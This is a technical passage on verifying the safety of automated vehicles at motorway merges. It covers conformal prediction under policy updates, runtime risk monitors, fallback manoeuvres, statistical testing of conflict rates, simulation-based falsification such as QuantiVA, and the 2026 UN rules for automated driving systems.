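*Conformal prediction* bounds the error of a prediction with a chosen probability and makes no assumptions about the predictor. Suppose a program predicts the path of an approaching car, and engineers have 99 recorded paths that they did not use to train it. For each path, they measure the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during the encounter. Suppose the 90th smallest of these errors is 2.1 metres. The next driver's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it is at most 2.1 metres with a probability of at least 90%. The vehicle can plan to keep its minimum distance from every point within 2.1 metres of the predicted path. In general, for N recordings and a probability of at most α that the error exceeds the bound,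 engineers use the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error.

This reasoning requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the probabilities must stay the same if the new driver trades places with any recorded one. A new plan breaks this condition. With a margin of 2.1 metres, the vehicle might pass closer to the driver than any car in the recordings, and she might swerve further from her predicted path. Engineers could record her new behaviour and calculate a new margin, but the new margin would change the plan and her behaviour again.

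Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, solve this by changing the policy in stages and enlarging the margin before each change. They start with a margin wide enough to be safe, run the policy many times, and find the margin q that would have been enough. The next margin is

r_new = q + β × (size of the policy change),

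where β limits how far another road user's path can shift for each unit of change in the vehicle's controls. The size of the change depends in turn on r_new. If the controls change at most in proportion to the margin, the two constants combine into one number κ. When the margin shrinks, r_new = q + κ(r_old − r_new), so

r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).

For example, if the old margin is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.25, the new margin is 1.04 metres. The 0.24 metres added to q allows for the other person's response to the new plan.

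The researchers tested this in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from a car, using a predictor that ignores the car's effect on the pedestrian. The margin shrank until it settled near 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate of 90%. When the researchers used q alone, the pedestrian almost never stayed within the margin in the early stages, probably because they had measured q while the car kept its distance and the next plan took it closer. The 90% guarantee therefore failed in those stages, although leaving the margin is not the same as colliding.

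In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others, and its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre. No method caused a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions. The proof that the margins converge requires κ below one third, but this test used 0.6, so the proof does not cover the convergence observed here. The safety formula only requires κ below 1.

The guarantee has 95% confidence at each stage, so over 20 stages the permitted 5% chances of failure add up to 100%. Engineers can correct this by allowing only a 0.25% chance of failure at each stage. With 1,000 runs per stage, they would then have to cover 95.5% of the observed errors instead of 93.9%, a small increase.

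The method is harder to apply to human drivers because the constant β exists only if a small change in the vehicle's movements produces a small change in the driver's. If a slightly earlier merge makes a driver hold her speed instead of yielding, her position five seconds later can differ by six metres, however small the change in timing. The method also assumes that people respond to the same policy in the same way at every stage, so it does not account for the gradual learning that Sagheb and colleagues observed.

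Engineers can still limit the size of an update without knowing β. Suppose a new merge policy controls only 10% of encounters at first. If *q*, the conflict probability after an aborted merge, is at most 5% and drivers do not change their behaviour in the other 90% of encounters, the new policy can raise the average conflict probability by at most 0.5 percentage points. Individual decisions to go could still exceed the 1% limit in the encounters that the new policy controls.

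### Detecting drivers outside the model

A vehicle in traffic needs a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks during each encounter whether the model still fits and how high the risk is. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents*, Prashar (2024) uses a monitor that flags a driver whose movements differ from the prediction by more than the conformal margin. With a 90% margin, it also flags about one ordinary driver in ten.

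After an alarm, Prashar's planner widens the margin to cover all distributions of errors within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recorded one. For instance, if the divergence is at most 0.05, a margin that covers 97% of the recorded errors still covers at least 90% of the new ones. The planner has to estimate the divergence while driving, and the guarantee fails if the estimate is too low.

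In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) instead monitor the risk, using an *interval hidden Markov model*. The monitor receives observations but not the true state, and the model specifies each transition probability only as an interval. For any sequence of observations, the monitor reports the highest risk consistent with those intervals.

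In a traffic version of their worked example, an approaching driver will either keep the gap open or close it within the next second, and the camera images do not yet show which. The probability that she closes it is between 0.1 and 0.3, so the monitor reports the upper bound, 0.3. If the alarm threshold is 0.2, this monitor raises an alarm, while one that uses a single estimate of 0.15 would not.

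Skurka and colleagues compared both kinds of monitor with an ideal one that uses the true probabilities. The tests involved a landing aircraft, two robots and a board game, but no road traffic. On one of the robot problems, the monitor with single estimates underestimated the risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the interval monitor almost always overestimated it. On another robot problem, the interval monitor took about 20 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 1.8 for the monitor with single estimates. The computation for the largest problem, with 21,520 states, did not finish within 12 hours.

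The monitor is guaranteed not to underestimate the risk only if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals. Skurka and colleagues calculate the intervals from a prior interval and imaginary observations, a method with no guaranteed error rate. When they withheld some state variables in the board game, the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. A driver's expectation of the automated vehicle would be such a missing variable. The vehicle therefore also needs to check how well the model fits, for example by using the probability that the model assigned to the driver's latest action.

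Gradual learning by drivers may not show in any single encounter, but engineers can detect it by counting how many drivers yield over many encounters. If at least 80% of drivers still yield, the probability that 29 or more of the next 100 hold their speed is at most 2%, so such a count is a good reason to stop relying on the old interval. If engineers repeat the check every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach about 22%, so they need to account for the number of checks when choosing the threshold.

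### Fallback manoeuvres and excessive caution

An alarm is useful only if the vehicle can still do something safe. The *fallback manoeuvre* should not depend on the model that has just failed, so engineers have to check it against a worst-case driver or against all movements that the traffic rules allow. On a ramp, the simplest fallback is to stay out of the main lane and stop. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, and a half-second delay in the monitor adds another 10, so the alarm has to come at least 60 metres before the end of the ramp.

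Once the vehicle has started to move over, it can only complete the merge or abort it, with a conflict risk of up to 5% if the driver holds her speed. A false alarm at this stage can create a new danger, whereas one before the vehicle starts to move over delays it by a few seconds.

A larger set of possible movements causes more false alarms. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in Volvo's City Safety system. Below 35 miles per hour, the system calculates everywhere the car could be within the next half second and checks for objects there. At higher speeds, the area becomes so large that the system would intervene too often. The paper's method finds the smallest area that contains a chosen share of recorded trajectories. This reduces interventions, but for the merge, an area that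 contains 85% of the trajectories could leave out every driver who holds her speed.

Too much caution can also stop traffic. The robust planner in the crossing test let the driver go first in 98% of cases. Broaddus and colleagues cite documented cases of automated vehicles that fail to proceed when others yield to them. On a ramp, such a vehicle holds up everyone behind it, and drivers in the main lane may learn that yielding to it is pointless.

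Sudden stops endanger the cars behind. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them must be at least the speed multiplied by the second driver's reaction time to avoid a collision. At 20 m/s with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 30 metres. A driver following 20 metres behind would hit an automated vehicle that brakes to a stop, and the field studies suggest that people follow automated vehicles more closely than they follow other vehicles. Alhuraish and colleagues found that Waymo vehicles slowed by a median of 2.4 km/h in the two seconds after another car cut in, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven cars. The difference is small, and the study has no data on rear-end crashes.

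Engineers can detect excessive caution by measuring how many gaps drivers offered that the vehicle did not use, how long it stood still on the ramp, and how often drivers behind it braked hard. They also have to include the cars behind the vehicle in the definition of a conflict. Otherwise a policy could meet the 1% limit for drivers in the main lane by braking in ways that endanger drivers on the ramp.

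## Testing whether the guarantee holds in traffic

An assessor has to accept or reject the claim that the merging vehicle causes a conflict in at most 1% of the encounters in which it goes. The engineers argue from 2,000 recorded encounters that at least 82% of drivers yield. They also assume that an aborted merge ends in a conflict at most 5% of the time, so the risk of going is at most 0.90% (18% × 5%). The assessor could test the claim by running the vehicle and counting conflicts, but conflicts are rare, so the count takes a long time to become informative, and a bad result does not show which part of the argument is wrong.

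### Checking each assumption

The assessor needs encounters that the engineers did not use to choose the states, fit the driver model, calculate the intervals or tune the policy. It is better to set aside whole days or whole ramps for this. Splitting one day's recordings at random is not enough, because encounters a few minutes apart share the same weather and congestion.

The assessor also has to fix the pass mark in advance and cap the number of attempts. If engineers submit 20 policies that all slightly exceed the safety limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

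The easiest check needs no traffic. The assessor simulates the model with nature's worst-case probabilities and checks that about 0.90% of runs end in a conflict. A clearly higher rate means the calculation contains an error. Next, the assessor uses new recordings of human drivers merging on the ramp to check whether others yield to them as often as the model predicts in each situation. The assessor then runs the automated vehicle, logs every state, joint action and outcome, and checks whether drivers respond to it as they do to human drivers in the same states. Finally, the assessor counts the conflicts.

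Checking the yield rate and the conflict rate after aborted merges separately can reveal a fault that the total conflict count doesn't show. Suppose the vehicle starts to merge in 1,000 test encounters, 750 drivers yield, and 5 of the 250 aborted merges end in a conflict. The overall conflict rate is 0.5%, well under the limit. But if 82% of drivers yielded, the expected number would be 820 with a standard deviation of about 12, so 750 yields are inconsistent with the model. The vehicle met the limit only because 2% of aborted merges ended in a conflict instead of 5%. If 5% did so on wet roads, the overall conflict rate would be 1.25%.

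| Fault | Sign in the test data | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| The state omits something that affects drivers | Earlier behaviour still helps to predict who yields | Choice of states |
| The driver model is wrong in some situations | Yields match the prediction overall but not within groups | Driver model |
| The intervals are too narrow | New data contradict more intervals than the permitted error allows | Interval formula, independence of the data |
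| Aborted merges are more dangerous than assumed | Drivers yield as predicted, but more than 5% of aborts end in a conflict | Estimate of *q*, model of the cars' motion |
| The calculation contains an error | Simulations of the model itself exceed the bound | Worst-case calculation |
| The vehicle misjudges the state | It goes in states where the shield should have blocked it | Perception, shield |
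| Drivers treat the vehicle differently | Predictions hold for human merges but not for the vehicle's | Recordings, which now have to include the vehicle |
| Drivers change over time | Predictions hold at first, then drift | Age of the data, width of the intervals |
| The bound is far too cautious | Almost no conflicts and many unused gaps | Amount of data, grouping of situations |

### What counting alone can establish

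If the true conflict rate were exactly 1%, 16 or more conflicts in 1,000 encounters would occur less than 5% of the time, so the assessor can reject the claim after such a count. Four or fewer would also occur less than 5% of the time, so the assessor can then accept it. With 5 to 15 conflicts, the assessor can neither accept nor reject the claim. A vehicle with a true rate of 0.45% would have only a 53% chance of passing. With 2,000 encounters, the maximum for passing is 12 conflicts, and the same vehicle would have an 88% chance.

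The smallest possible test is one without any conflicts. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none in n independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

Every conflict that does occur makes the test longer. These are the numbers of encounters needed for 95% confidence:

| Limit per encounter | No conflicts | One conflict | Two conflicts |
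|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

A thousand vehicles that each merge ten times a day would take 300 days to complete 3 million encounters. The encounters must also be independent and typical of later use. Three million merges in one dry summer provide little evidence about winter, and strictly speaking, an update that changes the policy restarts the count. The numbers are even larger for whole fleets. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) cites an argument by Koopman that demonstrating a reasonable rate of catastrophic failures can take hundreds of billions of miles if driving is the only evidence.

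Engineers can establish a low bound with less data if they use a model and estimate its parts separately. Suppose a dangerous outcome requires a driver to accelerate hard and the vehicle's abort then to fail. If no driver accelerates hard in 3,700 recorded encounters, and no abort fails in 3,700 hard accelerations staged on a test track, each probability is below 1 in 1,000. The combined bound is one in a million with 95% confidence, from 7,400 trials instead of 3 million. Testing the abort as many times on the road would take millions of encounters, because drivers so rarely accelerate hard. But the shorter test is valid only if the staged cases resemble real ones, and the cars on a test track do not have ordinary drivers.

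### From encounters to kilometres and crashes

A bound per encounter says nothing about a kilometre of driving until engineers combine it with *exposure*, the number of encounters per kilometre. If a vehicle meets n_i encounters of type i per kilometre, and the conflict probability in each is at most p_i, then

conflicts per kilometre ≤ Σ_i n_i × p_i.

If a vehicle merges once every 20 kilometres and the probability of a conflict is bounded at 1% per merge, it has at most one merging conflict per 2,000 kilometres on average. In a city where it merges every 5 kilometres, the same policy could cause one per 500 kilometres. The total conflict rate must also include turns, crossings and lane changes, each with its own bound.

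Exposure has to be counted in encounters as the bound defines them. In the merge example, each approaching car begins a new encounter. If ten cars pass before the vehicle gets onto the motorway, a limit of 1% per encounter permits a total risk of almost 10%. If the limit instead applies to each decision to go, and the vehicle goes once, the total risk is at most 1%.

Estimating crashes from conflicts requires another ratio, the number of conflicts per collision. Shetty and colleagues use 1,490 for left turns. With that figure, one conflict per 2,000 kilometres would mean one collision per 3 million kilometres, or about that. But the figure is for a different manoeuvre, and the ratio depends on how people brake and swerve in the last second. If there were one collision for every 150 conflicts involving an automated vehicle, the same conflict rate would mean one collision per 300,000 kilometres.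 A new policy can also reduce the number of conflicts while making the remaining ones more severe, for example by merging less often but at a higher closing speed. Engineers therefore have to record how severe each conflict was as well as how many there were.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation can supply millions of encounters. In a *closed-loop* simulation, the vehicle and the simulated drivers respond to each other, so the resulting conflict rate is only as accurate as the models of those drivers.

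The greatest risk is testing a policy against the same driver model used to train it. If simulated drivers yield to the vehicle 85% of the time and real drivers only 70%, the conflict rate is up to 0.75% in simulation but up to 1.5% in traffic. Training makes this worse, because the policy may learn to rely on a quirk of the model, such as a simulated driver who always brakes once the vehicle touches the lane marking. Testers can reduce the risk by using a second driver model that other engineers built from different data, preferably with a different method. They can also set the probability of yielding to the lower end of its interval.

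Ordinary simulation is inefficient when failures are rare, so testers search for them. A search program varies the speeds, gaps and driver responses to bring the cars progressively closer together. It can find failures quickly, but the number it finds does not measure how often they would happen in traffic.

*Importance sampling* recovers the rate by weighting each result. If p(x) is the probability of situation x in traffic and g(x) its probability in the test, the estimated conflict rate from N runs is

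(1/N) Σ_i c_i × p(x_i) / g(x_i),

where c_i is 1 if run i ends in a conflict and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 driver in 10,000 accelerates hard, a tenth of these cases end in a conflict, and nothing else causes one. The true rate is 1 in 100,000. If testers make the simulated driver accelerate hard in half of 10,000 runs, about 500 runs end in a conflict. Each counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a conflict, which gives the right rate, 0.1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 53 million runs for the same precision.

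But the weights depend on the driver model. If 1 real driver in 1,000 accelerates hard, the estimate is ten times too low, and the simulation will not reveal the error. The method also misses any kind of failure the test never generates, so g(x) must be above zero wherever a conflict could occur.

### Which driver behaviour a controller can tolerate

Testers can also work out which driver behaviour a finished controller can handle, then check whether real drivers stay within it. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020) give a simple case in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*. An automated car and another car are each a distance d from a crossing of width w. The automated car, at speed v, clears the crossing after (d + w)/v seconds. The cars do not collide if the other car, at speed u, takes longer than this to reach the crossing, which means d/u > (d + w)/v.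 (The paper prints this condition with the two speeds swapped.) With d = 30 metres, w = 10 metres and v = 10 m/s, the other car must stay below 7.5 m/s, and the tester needs no further model of its driver.

For harder cases, the method learns such a limit from recordings of what the driver did in each situation and from the results of S-TaLiRo, a program that searches for driver behaviour that makes the controller fail. A classifier then draws a boundary that includes all the recorded behaviour and excludes as much of the failure-causing behaviour as it can. S-TaLiRo searches again within this boundary, and the process repeats until the search finds no more failures or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

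Chen and colleagues applied this to an automated car that changes lanes in front of a human driver. The state consisted of the distances between the two cars along and across the road, the difference in their speeds, and the automated car's heading. The driver chose only her acceleration. The automated car had to avoid a collision, stay within the two lanes and finish the lane change in time. The recordings came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving.

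At first the search could use any physically possible acceleration, and it made the lane change fail by having the driver speed up and block the car. After four rounds, the method had learned an upper limit on the driver's acceleration in each state, and the search found no more failures. When the researchers removed collision avoidance from the controller, the search found a collision, so the method can also expose a bad controller. The lane-change calculation took about 30 seconds on average.

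The study calls the controller verified, but this means only that a random search found no counterexample. The statistical guarantee concerns the boundary. For N independent recorded points and a classifier with k features, the probability that more than a share ε of new points falls outside a single boundary surface is at most

Σ_{j=0}^{k+2} C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^{N−j}.

With ten features, about 1,950 points are enough for 95% confidence that at most 1% of new points fall outside the boundary. But each point is a snapshot, and snapshots from the same lane change are not independent. If each lane change contains 50 snapshots and 1% of snapshots fall outside, up to half of all lane changes could leave the boundary at some moment.

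The guarantee also assumes that new points come from the same distribution as the recordings, so it does not cover drivers who accelerate more often in front of an automated car. Testers can check this assumption on the road by counting how often drivers exceed the learned limit, which takes far fewer encounters than counting collisions.

### QuantiVA

The previous study checked a controller with a simple model of two cars. *QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested a complete driving system, from cameras to steering, without using knowledge of its internal design. The system was Interfuser, which at the time ranked first on a public leaderboard for the CARLA driving simulator.

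Each traffic scenario has 12 parameters, eight of which describe the weather and the position of the sun. The researchers chose settings at random, ran the simulation and recorded the smallest distance between the automated car and any other road user. A run counted as safe if this distance was at least 0.2 metres.

They then trained a small neural network f to predict the smallest distance from the parameters, and measured its largest error λ on the sampled runs. A verification program checked whether f − λ stayed above 0.2 metres for every setting. To bound the share of settings where the error exceeds λ by ε, with confidence 1 − η, the method needs

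K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1)

independent samples. Li and colleagues used ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 samples. The resulting guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of settings. Simple counting without a failure would need only 688 samples for the same statement, but it would not show which settings are dangerous.

If f − λ falls below 0.2 metres for some settings but no sampled run was unsafe, the method gives a weaker certificate based only on the samples. It can also split the range of the most influential parameter in two and examine each half.

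Five of the nine test cases received one of the two certificates: emergency braking, following a pedestrian, and one of the two pedestrian crossings. The search found failures in the other four, including every case where a car cut in, which is the situation closest to a merge. As a check, the researchers ran a genetic algorithm on the braking and following cases for up to 14 days. This kind of search repeatedly combines and alters the most dangerous settings. It found no failures in cases with the stronger certificate. In one case with the weaker certificate, it found 6 failures in 3,150 runs, which is compatible with the permitted 1%.

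QuantiVA also revealed faults that a collision count would miss. In some cases λ was unusually large because the car's behaviour was hard to predict. The researchers traced this to the car stopping in the middle of the road for a red light that was far away or did not exist. These stops made the system look safer because they kept the car away from other road users.

The guarantee applies to parameter settings, not to encounters in traffic. The researchers sampled evenly across each parameter's range, so dense fog counted as much as clear weather. They also assumed that other road users behave deterministically once the parameters are set, which leaves out drivers who might or might not yield in the same situation. They acknowledge that the method cannot yet be applied directly to real roads.

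The samples took an average of 390 hours per case, or 99.98% of the total time. For a limit of one in a million, the formula requires 15.8 million samples. At about 2.3 minutes each, these would take roughly 70 years of simulation, although many computers could share the work.

### How far the road evidence goes

A direct test would drive a vehicle on a real ramp using a policy computed from a Markov game, learned intervals and a learned driver model. The closest studies each lack part of this. The interval games of He and Parker did not involve road traffic, and Sadigh and colleagues had no automated vehicle to control. The merge planners of Yan and Liu and of Liu and colleagues used no intervals and were tested among replayed cars. Chen and colleagues tested their controllers only in simulation, as did QuantiVA.

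Alhuraish and colleagues studied Waymo lane changes on public roads, but nobody compared those lane changes with a computed worst-case probability. None of these studies therefore compares a conflict bound from an interval game with the number of conflicts on a real road. Companies with large fleets may have made such comparisons without publishing them.

A first road test could be small, since 299 merges without a conflict are enough to support the 1% limit on one ramp. A safety driver would probably sit behind the wheel, and if she took over, nobody would know whether the merge would have ended in a conflict. Counting every takeover as a conflict is cautious, but even one takeover raises the required number of merges to 473.

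### What regulators ask for

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two texts with the same technical foundation, a UN Regulation and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, whose members each decide whether to turn it into national law.

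The binding text, the UN Regulation, is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but a notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

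The rules require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They set no maximum conflict probability, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft template had no single performance threshold. According to Inside Global Tech, the evidence should come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirms that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

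A 1% bound for merges could support one claim in such a case, but the manufacturer would also have to show how the vehicle compares with a competent and careful driver. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply this standard, with no approach presumed better than another. Engineers could count how often careful human drivers cause conflicts when merging on the same ramp, using the same definition of a conflict. If those drivers cause conflicts in 0.3% of merges, a bound of 1% does not show that the vehicle matches them. The guidance was still a draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), with a refined version expected for a meeting in September 2026.

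Simulation evidence must also meet credibility criteria, according to UN News. For a merge, the manufacturer therefore has to justify the simulated drivers too. After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report on their performance. This monitoring could record the encounters needed to test a bound in real traffic.

For now, national rules differ. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the EU. The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) to request comments on the draft template. It also plans to replace its 2017 guidance one chapter at a time, according to its *Updating and Expanding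 Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*.
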